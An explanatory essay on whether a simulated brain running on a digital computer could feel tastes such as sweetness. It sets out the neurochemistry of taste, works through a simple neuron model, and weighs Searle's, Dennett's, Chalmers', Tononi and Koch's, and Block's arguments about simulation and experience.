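# Does a simulated brain on silicon lack the chemistry needed for feeling, such as taste?

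## How a living brain produces taste, and what a digital copy contains

In a living brain, ions carry electrical currents, and most cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals. A digital simulation stores the brain's state as numbers and updates them using rules that describe how the brain changes. Some people conclude that a simulated brain could never taste sugar or feel pain, because it would lack the molecules and their reactions. Others reply that sensation travels through the nervous system as electrical signals, and they point to people who taste or smell something when a doctor applies a current to a nerve or to the brain.

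The dispute is about experience, or feeling, meaning what it is like for someone to taste, smell or hurt. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to the idea of conscious digital machines, gives the taste of chocolate as a standard example. Experiencing a taste is different from detecting a substance or reacting to it. Cells in the human gut detect sugar with the same sweet receptor as the tongue and release hormones in response, but *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) concludes that people consciously perceive sweetness only when the receptors in the mouth respond.

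Functionalism is the view that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts consist of. If that is right, a silicon system whose parts affected one another just as a brain's do would taste what the brain tastes. Biological naturalism, which the philosopher John Searle named and defended, is the view that experience depends on particular biological processes, so the right program alone is not enough to produce it.

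"Chemistry" here can also mean either the chemistry of the tastant or that of the nervous system that responds to it. A tastant is a substance, such as sugar or quinine, that sets off a taste by acting on cells in the mouth. The route from a spoonful of sugar to the brain shows where the tastant stops being involved.

### From sugar to the gustatory cortex

Sugar dissolves in saliva and reaches the taste buds. Humans have about 5,000 taste buds, each a cluster of roughly 50 to 100 cells. Type II cells in the buds respond to sweet, bitter and savoury (umami) substances, and most carry receptors for only one of these qualities. The sweet receptor is a pair of joined proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, in the cell's outer membrane.

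The receptor works by changing shape. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, froze copies of the receptor and imaged them with an electron microscope, with and without a sweetener. The outer part of T1R2, one of the receptor's two proteins, has two lobes that open and close like a clamshell. In a receptor that paired human T1R2 with mouse T1R3, the sweetener sucralose, a chlorinated relative of table sugar, settled between these lobes and narrowed the opening from 112 to 103 degrees. That movement pushed the lower lobes of the two proteins about half a nanometre further apart. Wang and colleagues infer that natural sugars bind in much the same way. Cornut, Belloir and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*, note that sugars also bound to T1R3 in earlier experiments, and that researchers are not yet certain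 which of the two proteins passes the signal into the cell.

Very different substances can trigger the same sweet receptor. Besides sugars, Cornut and colleagues list certain amino acids, a handful of plant proteins, a synthetic compound some 230,000 times sweeter than table sugar, and even heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Conversely, lactisole, a compound from coffee beans, suppresses the sweetness of sugar that is still on the tongue. Von Molitor and colleagues report that when researchers gave the sweet-sensing cells of mice a receptor for bitter substances, the mice were drawn to bitter substances. The chemistry of a substance therefore matters a great deal for whether a given taste cell responds, but which molecule triggered the cell matters much less after that.

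Inside the cell, the standard account runs as follows.

1. The receptor's change of shape splits a protein on the inner side of the membrane, gustducin, and one fragment of it switches on an enzyme.
2. The enzyme produces a small messenger molecule, IP3, which releases calcium from stores within the cell.
3. The calcium opens a channel in the outer membrane, TRPM5, and sodium ions flow in.
4. The inflow makes the inside of the cell less negative. When the voltage has risen far enough, further sodium channels open and the cell fires an electrical impulse.
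5. The impulse opens a wide pore, CALHM1/3, through which ATP leaves the cell. ATP is better known as the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Here it acts as a messenger: it binds to receptors on the nerve ending and excites the nerve.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Mice that lack one or another of the molecules show weaker nerve responses to sweet substances, or none, which supports the scheme as a whole. Gustducin's role is the least certain. Mice without it still respond to sweet substances to some degree, and sugar failed to activate it in extracts of cow taste tissue. Von Molitor and colleagues add that researchers carried over many assumptions from work on bitter taste, sometimes on weak or contradictory evidence, and that sugars probably also trigger the cell's signalling by at least one other route. The evidence for the last step is stronger. *Recent advances in taste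 transduction and signaling* (Kinnamon and Finger, 2019) describes ATP as an obligatory transmitter for taste. In mice whose taste nerves lack ATP receptors, the nerves keep some response to touch but receive no taste signal from the buds.

The strength of a solution also affects a taste cell's electrical behaviour. *Taste Receptor Cells Generate Oscillating Receptor Potentials* describes recordings from taste cells whose voltage oscillated when sweet, bitter, savoury or salty substances arrived, with faster and larger swings at higher concentrations. The sample was only seven oscillating cells, but it illustrates how a chemical quantity in the mouth becomes an electrical pattern.

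Three cranial nerves carry the signal, but not the sugar itself, from the tongue and throat to the brainstem, where they end in a cluster of cells called the nucleus of the solitary tract. In humans, cells there send fibres directly to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In rodents, the signal first passes through another stop, the parabrachial nucleus, so a mouse's taste pathway is not an exact model of a person's. The thalamus then passes the signal to the gustatory cortex, the first part of the brain's outer layer to receive taste signals, which lies in and around a fold called the insula. Further connections run to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, where activity tracks a taste's pleasantness more closely than its strength.

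Brain imaging in people agrees with the anatomy. *Basic taste processing recruits bilateral anteroventral and middle dorsal insulae* (Yeung, Goto and Leung, 2017) pooled 16 studies with 238 participants and located the responses to basic tastes in the front and middle of the insula on both sides. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* (Long, Milbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes another pooled analysis, in which sweet substances activated the insula and the neighbouring frontal operculum across all 15 studies. These scans measure changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity, not what anyone feels. In one experiment that Long and colleagues describe, participants could not tell a sugar solution from a sucralose solution of matched sweetness, yet the sugar produced stronger responses in several brain regions, including the insula. A difference in brain activity,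 even in the gustatory cortex, may therefore not be one that the person can report.

Researchers also disagree about how the gustatory cortex represents different tastes. Some human studies found separate patches for different tastes. Others found no patch that consistently responded most to one taste, and the patterns of activity varied between people and from day to day in the same person. If the second group of studies is right, copying the taste of sugar would require reproducing a pattern across many cells, possibly a different one for each brain.

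Smell follows a shorter route. Molecules in the air, or vapours that rise from food at the back of the mouth, bind to receptor proteins on cells in the lining at the top of the nose. Because food vapours reach these cells, much of what people call the taste of food is smell. Binding starts a chain of reactions that opens ion channels, and the cell fires. Unlike taste cells, these receptor cells are neurons, and their fibres run through the base of the skull into the olfactory bulb, where fibres from cells with the same type of receptor converge on the same small clusters. The bulb's output cells connect to the olfactory cortex without going through the thalamus first. *Effective Connectivity in the Human Brain* reports an imaging study in which a sour taste activated the insula and the smell of mango activated a different set of regions, though both results rest on a lenient statistical threshold.

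### Why "electrical" and "chemical" are not rivals

A nerve impulse is a flow of ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 65 to 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Protein pumps in the membrane, powered by ATP, keep sodium ions scarce inside the cell and potassium ions plentiful. When the voltage rises to a critical level, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in, briefly making the inside positive. Those channels then close, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back. This takes a millisecond or two and triggers the same event in the next stretch of the fibre. Lee and Owyang (2017) note in *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* that potassium accumulates outside taste cells after they fire, and that neighbouring cells may clear it away.

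At the end of the fibre, most neurons turn the impulse into a chemical signal. The arriving voltage opens calcium channels, and calcium causes small packets of a transmitter to empty into the synapse, the narrow gap between two cells. The transmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the next cell, opening ion channels that change its voltage. In the taste bud, sour-sensing cells have a conventional synapse of this kind and release serotonin, while sweet-sensing cells have no packets and release ATP through the pore described above. A minority of neurons in the brain connect through pores that pass ions directly from one cell to the next, without a transmitter. Some transmitters also act as neuromodulators, chemicals that change the way many neurons respond, often over a wide area.

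Voltage opens the channels that release transmitters, and transmitters open the channels that change the voltage, so the electrical activity behind sensation is part of a chemical process. When an electric current produces a taste, it replaces the sugar and perhaps the taste cell, but the neurons it excites still move ions and release transmitters in the usual way. Such a case can therefore help show whether taste requires a chemical stimulus, but not whether it requires the brain's chemistry.

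### One neuron as a series of numbers

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest rules that neuroscientists use to simulate a neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, dV/dt is the rate at which it changes, and V_rest is its value at rest. I is the current that flows into the cell, R is the membrane's resistance, and RI is the voltage change that a steady input would eventually produce. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the neuron responds. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back harder the further it rises above rest. The equation alone never produces an impulse, so the modeller adds a second rule. When V reaches a threshold, the program records that the neuron has fired and resets V to V_rest.

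Take a resting voltage of −65 mV, a threshold of −50 mV, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a steady input with RI = 20 mV. Without a threshold, the voltage would climb towards −65 + 20 = −45 mV. Starting from rest, its exact course is

V(t) = −45 − 20 e^(−t/20)

with t in milliseconds. The neuron fires when V reaches −50 mV, that is, when 20 e^(−t/20) has shrunk from 20 to 5. This happens at t = 20 ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds. With the same input and an immediate reset, the model neuron goes on firing about 36 times a second. If RI were 15 mV or less, it would never fire at all.

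A computer usually reaches the result in small steps. At each step it works out the rate of change from the current value of V, multiplies by the length of the step and adds the result to V. With steps of one millisecond, the first update adds (1/20) × 20 = 1 mV, and the next adds slightly less because the leak has begun to pull. The stored values run like this:

| Time (ms) | Stored value of V (mV) |
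|---|---|
| 0 | −65.00 |
| 1 | −64.00 |
| 2 | −63.05 |
| 10 | −56.97 |
| 20 | −52.17 |
| 27 | −50.01 |
| 28 | −49.76: record an impulse, reset to −65 |

Those numbers are all that the simulation contains of the neuron. It has no membrane for sodium or potassium to cross when the value passes −50. The computer's circuits store each number as binary digits, with a high or low voltage representing each digit. These hardware voltages do not rise smoothly as the modelled voltage rises. Campero and colleagues cite the philosopher Corey Maley's distinction between analog and digital representation. An analog device represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that rises and falls with it, such as the height of mercury in a thermometer, while the physical magnitudes in a digital device represent only the number's digits.

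The steps also introduce a small error, since the table gives 28 milliseconds and the exact answer is 27.7. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond remove most of it. Some critics think such errors matter in a real brain. Campero and colleagues describe an objection by Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between brain, body and environment, and that digital computers can at best approximate the equations for such systems. This objection is about accuracy, and it would apply to a simulation of weather as much as to one of chemistry.

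### Two meanings of "the simulation lacks chemistry"

The complaint can mean, first, that the model leaves out a process. The integrate-and-fire rule has no variables for sodium, potassium, transmitters or calcium stores. If any of these affects how the neuron behaves, the model will eventually get that behaviour wrong. Adding detail could fix this. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that describe separately how readily sodium and potassium cross the membrane. These equations produce the impulse without a preset threshold. A modeller could also add a variable for the ATP that a taste cell releases and a rule for how it changes the nerve's voltage. Such variables are modelled chemistry, meaning that they represent chemical quantities in a program without the molecules being present. A brain emulation is a simulation meant to match a brain's internal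 causes and effects, as well as its outputs, at a chosen level of detail. It would need as much modelled chemistry as that level requires. Existing models of whole brains differ widely in how much they include.

The complaint that a simulation lacks chemistry can also mean that the chemical process is in the model but does not physically happen in the machine. When the number representing ATP goes up, the computer does not make any ATP. Adding detail could not change this, so it would be as true of a simulation that tracked every molecule in the brain as it is of the much simpler integrate-and-fire neuron.

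People who say that a simulation "lacks chemistry" often do not specify whether they mean that it lacks the chemicals themselves or that its program leaves out what those chemicals do. Philosophers' objections are ambiguous in the same way. Campero and colleagues discuss critics of the neuron doctrine, the idea that nerve impulses are the only brain activity needed to explain the mind. The critics think that this ignores much of what goes on in a brain. They might mean that neurochemistry itself matters for consciousness, which would count against any program, or only that a program has to include more than impulses, which a better program could do. Campero and colleagues also separate objections that digital consciousness is impossible from objections that it is hard to achieve in practice. Missing detail can be a serious practical problem, because a process that could be modeled in principle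 may still be too complicated to measure or need too much computation to simulate.

Functionalists have good reason to worry about processes that a simulation leaves out. If calcium stores or neuromodulators change how the parts of a brain affect one another, a simulation without them is organised differently and might have a different experience or none. But if the simulation reproduces those effects, most functionalists would say that the absence of actual calcium makes no difference to the experience. A biological naturalist can accept every improvement to the simulation and still hold that it does not taste sugar.

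These positions match the two complaints only loosely. As Campero and colleagues explain, someone can believe that computation determines consciousness and still deny that digital machines could be conscious, because they think the relevant computation is analog. Someone else can deny that computation is enough but accept that a digital machine might be conscious if its hardware meets some further physical condition. Defenders of the biological view also need not treat carbon as special in itself, and Campero and colleagues suggest they may be more likely to see it simply as a better building material.

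Someone might object that a simulated brain cannot feel because it has no noradrenaline. If adding a variable for noradrenaline, with accurate rules for its effects, would meet the objection, then the dispute is about how detailed the model must be, and experiments on the brain can help to settle it. If the person would still object, then the dispute is about whether modelled noradrenaline can play the same role in feeling as the real molecule, and more data about what noradrenaline does to neurons will not resolve it.

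## The argument that simulated chemistry is not chemistry

Searle argues that a simulated brain would feel nothing, however accurate the simulation. He first published his case in 1980 and restated it for three decades, usually alongside a thought experiment about a man in a room full of Chinese symbols. His argument about brain chemistry is separate from the thought experiment, though readers tend to treat the two as one. The chemistry argument matters much more for taste.

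### The Chinese room and the undigested pizza

The clearest step-by-step version is Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols by their shapes, as the rules direct, and hands back answers that a native speaker might have given, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle thinks that a computer running a program is in the same position, and he draws the moral in steps:

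1. Computer programs are formal, meaning that they handle symbols by rules that take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, so that a thought can be about an election or a dinner.
3. Handling symbols by formal rules is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

This argument is about meaning, so a reader could accept all four steps and still not know whether a simulated brain can taste anything. The taste of sugar doesn't need interpreting as a symbol does, and a baby can presumably taste it without understanding anything about it. Searle did claim that his conclusion about understanding Chinese also applies to perception, but the steps above give no separate reason to think so. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he complained that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had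 treated the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness, when it was about understanding, whether conscious or unconscious.

For that, Searle needs his claims about biology. He holds that brains cause experience through their "specific biochemical properties", and one of his examples is thirst. Some kinds of thirst arise when angiotensin II, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids), acts on the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and makes certain neurons there fire. Someone could write a simulation of those peptides that was accurate down to the last synapse. But someone could equally well simulate a stomach at work on a pizza, or petrol burning in an engine, and no one would expect the computer to digest a meal or drive a car. Put as premises, the reasoning runs:

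1. Processes in the brain cause experience through their particular biochemistry, much as processes in the stomach digest food.
2. A computer simulation reproduces the formal pattern of a process, at whatever level of detail the programmer chooses.
3. Reproducing the pattern of a biological process does not bring about its product. A simulation of digestion digests no pizza.
4. A simulation of a brain therefore does not produce experience merely by simulating the brain.

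In an interview with Almond (2009), Searle said that simulating a scanned brain in more detail, even down to subatomic particles, would not change his answer. He also accepted that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a person and have no mental life. His objection is therefore that the chemicals themselves are absent. Almond contrasts this with the physicist Roger Penrose's view that brains rely on physics that no computer can calculate. If Penrose is right, a simulated brain would not even behave correctly.

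Searle applied the argument to cocaine in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books. Cocaine slows the removal of noradrenaline from synapses. He imagined a computer built from beer cans, in which the cans match the pattern of the synapses and ping-pong balls bombarding them match the activity of the noradrenaline, to any accuracy one likes. He wrote that no neurobiologist seriously believes the cans must then be feeling a cocaine high. Pharmacologists now give dopamine a larger part in the high than noradrenaline, but the argument is the same for either. The example relies on the reader's incredulity, and it is hard to know how much weight to give that. Someone who had never met a conscious creature might find it just as incredible that a brain, a kilogram and a half of wet cells, could enjoy the taste of chocolate.

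In the same letter, Searle allowed that a system with a different chemistry, or in a different medium altogether, might also feel, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. An aeroplane must share a bird's ability to overcome gravity, and an artificial brain must share a real brain's power to cause experience. Searle also did not claim to have proved that a computer running a brain simulation is unconscious. He noted that his own computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why they could not give off consciousness as well. He thought this scientifically out of the question, but if it did happen, the hardware, not the program, would be responsible.

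These concessions leave open what chemistry, if any, feeling requires. Engineers can measure lift, so they know what an aeroplane has to copy from a bird, but nobody has identified the corresponding power in the brain. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, whose book review had prompted Searle's letter, raised this problem in his reply in The New York Review of Books. He asked what consciousness depends on, if not on what the units are or how they are arranged. Searle answered that any conscious system needs causal powers at least equal to the brain's. This is true almost by definition, as he admitted, and it leaves open which powers matter. They might be chemical, or they might be physical without being chemical. Others, including Ned Block and Anil Seth, have since discussed particular biological mechanisms. But even if Searle is right that a program is not enough, it does not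 follow that feeling requires noradrenaline or any other molecule.

### Rain that wets nothing and a black hole that bends no space

Searle also used weather as an example, telling Almond that forecasters simulate rainstorms all the time and nobody brings an umbrella when they turn on the computer. A simulated storm will not end a drought, and nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules. His slogan for all these cases was that simulation is not duplication.

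The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes the same point with gravity. Astrophysicists can simulate the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which has a mass of about four million suns and bends the space around it so severely that light cannot escape. The program represents that mass as a number. Storing that number adds no mass to the computer, so the space around the computer bends no more than before.

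In each of these examples, one can say what the simulation lacks. Rain wets things because it is water, a black hole bends space because it has mass, and digestion breaks the bonds in starch, protein and fat so that the body can absorb the pieces. A computer running the simulation contains no extra water or mass and no broken-down starch, so it cannot produce these effects. Extending the argument to taste would require identifying the physical ingredient that produces the experience of sweetness and showing that the computer lacks it. The two sides disagree about that ingredient. The examples do show that a perfect simulation can lack the central property of the thing it simulates.

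One reply is that a simulated storm is wet to the people simulated inside it. Hofstadter (1981) presents this argument in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue between three students. Chris, who studies physics, observes that a simulated hurricane does not flood the machine room. Sandy, who studies philosophy, answers that he is looking in the wrong place. A sufficiently detailed program could include people on the ground, and the wind and the drenching would be real to them. Someone outside would need to decode the computer's memory to find the damage, much as a radio operator decodes clicks to find the person sending them. Chris still holds that a simulated hurricane will never be genuinely wet, no matter how wet it seems to simulated people. Pat, who studies biology, adds that there is a real person at the other end of the radio link but no real storm behind the simulation.

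Sandy's reply improves the comparison in one respect. People who joke about umbrellas are asking whether simulated rain wets someone outside the simulation. But if a simulated brain did taste something, no one outside would taste it, just as a dinner guest doesn't taste the food in a neighbour's mouth. The lack of anything sweet in the machine room is therefore weak evidence that the simulated brain tastes nothing. The right comparison is a simulated tongue touching simulated sugar, where every modelled step from receptor to nerve would happen as it should.

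But the reply assumes what it needs to prove. Simulated rain can feel wet to simulated people only if they can feel, which a follower of Searle denies. A program could model the rain, the skin and the shiver without any experience. Sandy partly admits the weakness, calling it "pretty silly" to say that a simulated hurricane is a hurricane, and moves on to thought, where the case seems stronger.

### A simulated calculator really adds

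Sandy's stronger argument starts with arithmetic. When Pat insists that a simulation is only a simulation, Sandy asks whether computers' calculations are fake too. Pat concedes that computers get the right answers, so their calculations are "not exactly fake". If someone writes a program that simulates a pocket calculator and types in 17 + 25, the program displays 42. It has done the addition even though no pocket calculator is present, and the person can use the answer to pay a bill.

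A device adds if, whenever it starts in states that stand for the numbers *a* and *b*, it ends in a state that stands for *a* + *b*. This definition applies whatever the device is made of, so gears, transistors, water valves or a program that imitates any of them can meet it. A definition of digestion has to include food and the breaking of chemical bonds, so a program that imitates a stomach cannot meet it.

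In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett gave another example, a program that runs an oil refinery through sensors and valves. The computer actually controls the refinery rather than simulating control of it. Dennett called such abilities control powers, and he reported that Searle had conceded to him in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could in principle duplicate all the control powers of a human brain. The body attached to the chip would then eat, wince, and praise food like anyone else. Searle thought that it might still lack a mind, and Dennett asked what the missing power did. He argued that a physical power ought to have physical effects that an outsider could detect, and he doubted that those effects existed if they showed up in neither behaviour nor speech about one's own feelings. He wrote that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is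 food, and he thought the same of brains.

In a reply printed with the letter in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued that two machines can produce the same result by different means. A steam locomotive and an electric one, for example, can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance. He is right that equal performance does not prove that two machines work the same way. But the example also illustrates the functionalist's point, because both locomotives really do pull the train. Only one of them raises steam, so the question remains whether tasting is more like pulling a train or raising steam.

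In a dispute over whether a system can understand something that none of its parts understands, Searle mocked one of Dennett's claims by comparing it to "I digest pizza; my stomach and my digestive tract don't". Dennett suggested replacing "digest" with "enjoy", since nobody looks for an organ that enjoys the pizza when the whole person does. The change of verb also affects the digestion analogy, because enjoying a pizza includes tasting it, and enjoyment is much less obviously a chemical product than digestion is.

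#### Does the calculator add, or do its users?

Searle could resist the arithmetic example because he held that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets it. The man in the Chinese room could read his symbols as moves in a chess game, a person watching through the window could read them as stock market predictions, and Searle saw nothing in the symbols to settle who was right. If so, the simulated calculator adds only in the sense that people treat its display as a sum. The same would be true of an ordinary calculator, so a simulation can preserve adding, which was never a physical property of the device. A toothache is different because it hurts whether or not anybody interprets it.

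Critics think that this makes it too easy for something to count as computing. Maynard Smith objected that a computer can simulate the weather, an aeroplane landing or digestion, while nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane. In a 1997 reply to Searle's review of his book *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that whether a system has a given organisation is an objective fact. Everything has some organisation, just as everything has some mass, but it is still not trivial that the sun has the mass it does. If Chalmers is right, a calculator's organisation is as objective a fact as its weight, though people still choose to let its states stand for numbers rather than, say, musical notes.

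At a conference in 1991, the philosopher Larry Hauser presented a different difficulty for the calculator reply. His pocket calculator, Cal, calculates, and calculating is a kind of thinking. It seems to follow that Cal thinks, which most people would deny. They could avoid this conclusion by saying that Cal does not really calculate, because it lacks self-awareness or does not act on its own initiative. Hauser finds this and similar answers mostly inadequate, since people would often fail the same standards, or nobody could check whether they met them.

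The word "adding" can cover more than one thing. A child who adds 17 and 25 gets an answer and is also aware of working it out. The calculator example proves that a simulation can get the answer, but not that it can have the awareness. In Hofstadter's dialogue, Sandy says that a cash register can calculate without feeling what a schoolchild feels when doing sums. Chalmers makes the same distinction for "perception", which requires consciousness in a strong sense but not in a weak one, so subliminal perception counts only in the weak sense. "Tasting" has the same two senses. A simulated brain connected to chemical sensors could presumably taste sugar in the weak sense. Nobody has an example of a machine that uncontroversially tastes it in the strong sense, so functionalists need a different argument for that possibility.

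One such route is to deny that anything is left over once the weak sense is satisfied. In a 1995 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett rejected the intuition that a stimulus produces a further feel, distinct from our dispositions to react. If he is right, a simulation that detects, prefers, remembers and describes sweetness just as a person does has everything there is to tasting it. Searle replied that this denied the facts that a theory of consciousness has to explain, and he invited readers to pinch their forearms. He said that if you seem to have a feeling, you have it. A biological naturalist and a functionalist of Dennett's kind therefore disagree about whether there is any further feel for a simulation to lack.

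### Properties of organisation and properties of material

Chalmers sorts these examples by asking whether a property must remain when a system's parts are replaced with parts of a different material that have the same effects on one another. If it must remain through any such replacement, the property depends only on the system's organisation, and Chalmers calls it an organisational invariant. Adding is an organisational invariant. Digestion is not, because metal parts that interacted in the same pattern as enzymes and starch would not break down food. Flying is not one either, because an aeroplane can have the same internal organisation on the ground as in the air. A simulation with the same organisation as the original shares its organisational invariants, so a simulated calculator adds, but it may not share other properties, such as the wetness of a storm.

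Organisation here includes what happens inside the brain as well as outward behaviour. Searle had pointed to patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can leave a person conscious but unable to move. He argued that they functioned just like unconscious people, so organisation could not be what mattered. Chalmers answered that only their behaviour was the same. Much goes on inside a paralysed patient's head that does not go on in an unconscious person's, and all of it is part of the organisation. A program that only gave the right answers to questions about dessert would therefore not share a brain's organisation.

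The test makes the question precise but does not answer it for taste. If the parts of a person's gustatory cortex were replaced and all their interactions preserved, the replacements would respond to sugar exactly as the neurons did, and the person would still say that it was sweet. This would not show whether the person still felt the sweetness, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

Chalmers gives a reason why taste is so much harder to classify than digestion. Someone who knew the laws of physics and every physical fact about a stomach could deduce that it was digesting a pizza. He thinks the same person could know every physical fact about a brain and still need further laws, connecting physical processes with experience, to deduce that it was having an experience. If he is right, the analogy between digestion and taste is weaker, because observers can tell that a computer digests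 nothing by checking what happens to the pizza, but they have no comparable way to tell that it tastes nothing.

Chalmers concludes that experience is not itself a physical property. Searle rejected this and thought of experience as a higher-level feature of the brain, caused by neurons and located in them, as liquidity is a feature of a body of water and not of single molecules. Their disagreement does not settle what a simulation could feel. Chalmers notes that his view alone is neutral about which physical systems support experience. The laws linking physical systems to experience might depend on organisation, in which case silicon could have experience, or on particular molecules. He believes they depend on organisation, mainly because of a thought experiment in which silicon gradually replaces a person's neurons.

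Hofstadter's Sandy argues more briefly for the same view, saying that billions of physically different human brains all support thinking, so the pattern they share must be what matters. But those brains also share their chemistry. They all use sodium, potassium, glutamate and noradrenaline, so their differences cannot show whether the pattern would be enough without the molecules. Pat, in the same dialogue, also fairly asks how anybody would establish that a computer had the same pattern.

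Neurons in a brain act directly on one another, whereas two modelled neurons in a digital simulation may be two numbers in memory, neither of which acts on the other. A processor reads the first number, does some arithmetic and changes the second. Koch thinks this lack of direct action is decisive, but most functionalists would say the arrangement is good enough, since the second number still depends on the first in the right way.

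### Integrated information theory

Koch has a theoretical reason for his black hole analogy. He accepts integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has revised several times since, with Koch among his collaborators. According to the theory, a physical system has experience to the extent that its parts together constrain one another's past and future states beyond what they do separately. A quantity called phi (Φ) measures this.

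A pair of switches shows the idea, in a simplified form that follows the early versions of the theory. Each switch is either 0 or 1, and both update at the same moment. In one circuit, each switch copies the other. If switch A is now 1 and switch B is now 0, then A must previously have been 0 and B must have been 1. The present state picks out one of four possible past states, which amounts to 2 bits of information. Now treat the switches separately, and let random noise take the place of the signal from the other one. The present state of A says nothing about A's own past, because A copied B, and likewise for B. The parts supply 0 bits, so

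Φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

In another circuit, each switch copies itself. The whole again supplies 2 bits about its past, but each switch now supplies 1 bit on its own, so Φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. The two switches are unconnected, and according to the theory the pair has no experience. For a larger system, Φ is calculated using whichever possible division loses the least information, and later versions of the theory define Φ differently, but the contrast between connected and unconnected parts remains.

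This calculation depends on which physical parts act on which. Tononi and Koch argue that an ordinary computer scores low on this measure because each transistor directly affects only a handful of others, and the processor handles numbers in small groups as they pass through narrow channels. They conclude that the hardware divides into many tiny integrated systems, with no large one that corresponds to the simulated brain. Changing the software does not rewire the machine, so on this view a computer that simulated a person eating a mango would have no more experience than it has while preparing a payroll, even if the simulated person described the flavour perfectly. Koch compares experience to gravity because he thinks both belong to the physical thing itself and calculating them does not produce them.

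This support is only as strong as the theory, which is highly controversial. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything like a whole brain, because the number of ways to divide a system grows far too quickly with its size. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. He took this to refute the theory, while Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter describing the theory as pseudoscience, and others defended it as a bold hypothesis that experiments could test. A functionalist can also ask why the connections between transistors should matter more than the dependence of one modelled neuron on another, which is just as real if Chalmers is right about organisation. Supporters of the theory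 choose the level at which Φ is greatest, but a functionalist need not accept that rule.

If the theory is true, though, it supports Searle's conclusion that a simulated brain on an ordinary computer tastes nothing, but not the idea that the missing molecules are the reason. An engineer could build a chip with a separate physical element for each neuron and direct two-way connections between them, as in the brain. The chip could have a high Φ, and so could feel, without any noradrenaline or ATP. The right chemistry would also not be enough for feeling. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons and uses many of the same transmitters as the cortex, yet people who lose it remain conscious. Tononi and Koch explain this by its wiring, which consists largely of separate modules that do not feed into one another. On their theory, even Searle's beer cans might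 feel something if they physically acted on one another as neurons do.

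## Which chemical processes might feeling need?

Searle held that brains cause experience through their biochemistry, but he never identified which part was responsible. Philosophers and neuroscientists have since proposed several candidates, from how neurons pass on signals to how an organism keeps itself alive. The proposals differ in how much of taste they imply a digital simulation could not produce.

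Eating something sweet can involve several feelings, and they can change separately. Sweetness, the quality that distinguishes sugar from salt, can stay the same while its pleasantness varies. In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac reported that hungry volunteers enjoyed a sugar solution at first but came to dislike it after swallowing enough, although it still tasted sweet. Volunteers who spat it out went on enjoying it. Hunger and nausea differ from both sweetness and pleasantness because they concern the state of the body, and a person can feel them with nothing in the mouth.

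Much of the evidence for the proposals comes from animals. Every animal that researchers commonly take to be conscious has a metabolism, moving ions and chemical synapses, but it also has DNA, which hardly anyone thinks is needed to taste sugar. Showing that a process is necessary, rather than just common, requires explaining why experience would be absent without it or finding a case where removing only that process removes the experience.

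### Signals that switch between electricity and chemistry

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), distinguishes a causal role from its realizer, the mechanism that fills the role. For example, glass and cast iron are both fragile, meaning they break when struck, but glass is fragile because its molecules have no regular arrangement, and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks. Similarly, a sweet-sensing cell in the mouth has the role of exciting a nerve when sugar arrives, which it does by releasing ATP. An electrode could excite the same nerve by a different mechanism. Functionalists think experience depends only on the roles, but Block thinks it may also depend on their realizers.

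In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that neurons might work with different ions, or perhaps even in silicon, provided that the mechanisms were similar. His main candidate for a mechanism that feeling might need is the brain's constant switching between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. A digital computer uses only electronic signals. Block called his proposal "just a speculation", and he gave even odds on whether to judge other beings by their computations or by their underlying mechanisms.

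Block finds a hint in evolution. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals, have an almost purely electrical nervous system for at least one stage of their lives. Block calls them an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals whose neurons signalled chemically gave rise to insects, octopuses and people. He acknowledges that biologists still disagree about which animals came first. Comb jellies have survived for more than 500 million years, so they are a dead end only in the sense that they did not lead to more complex animals.

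In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) gives a simpler reason why complex animals use both electrical and chemical signals. A nervous system that broadcast chemicals without targeted connections would be slow. A purely electrical one would be fast, but might not be easy to rewire through learning. Chemical synapses make learning easier, so natural selection could have favoured them even if they had nothing to do with feeling. Godfrey-Smith also sees nothing in the switching between electrical and chemical signals that would help explain why experience exists.

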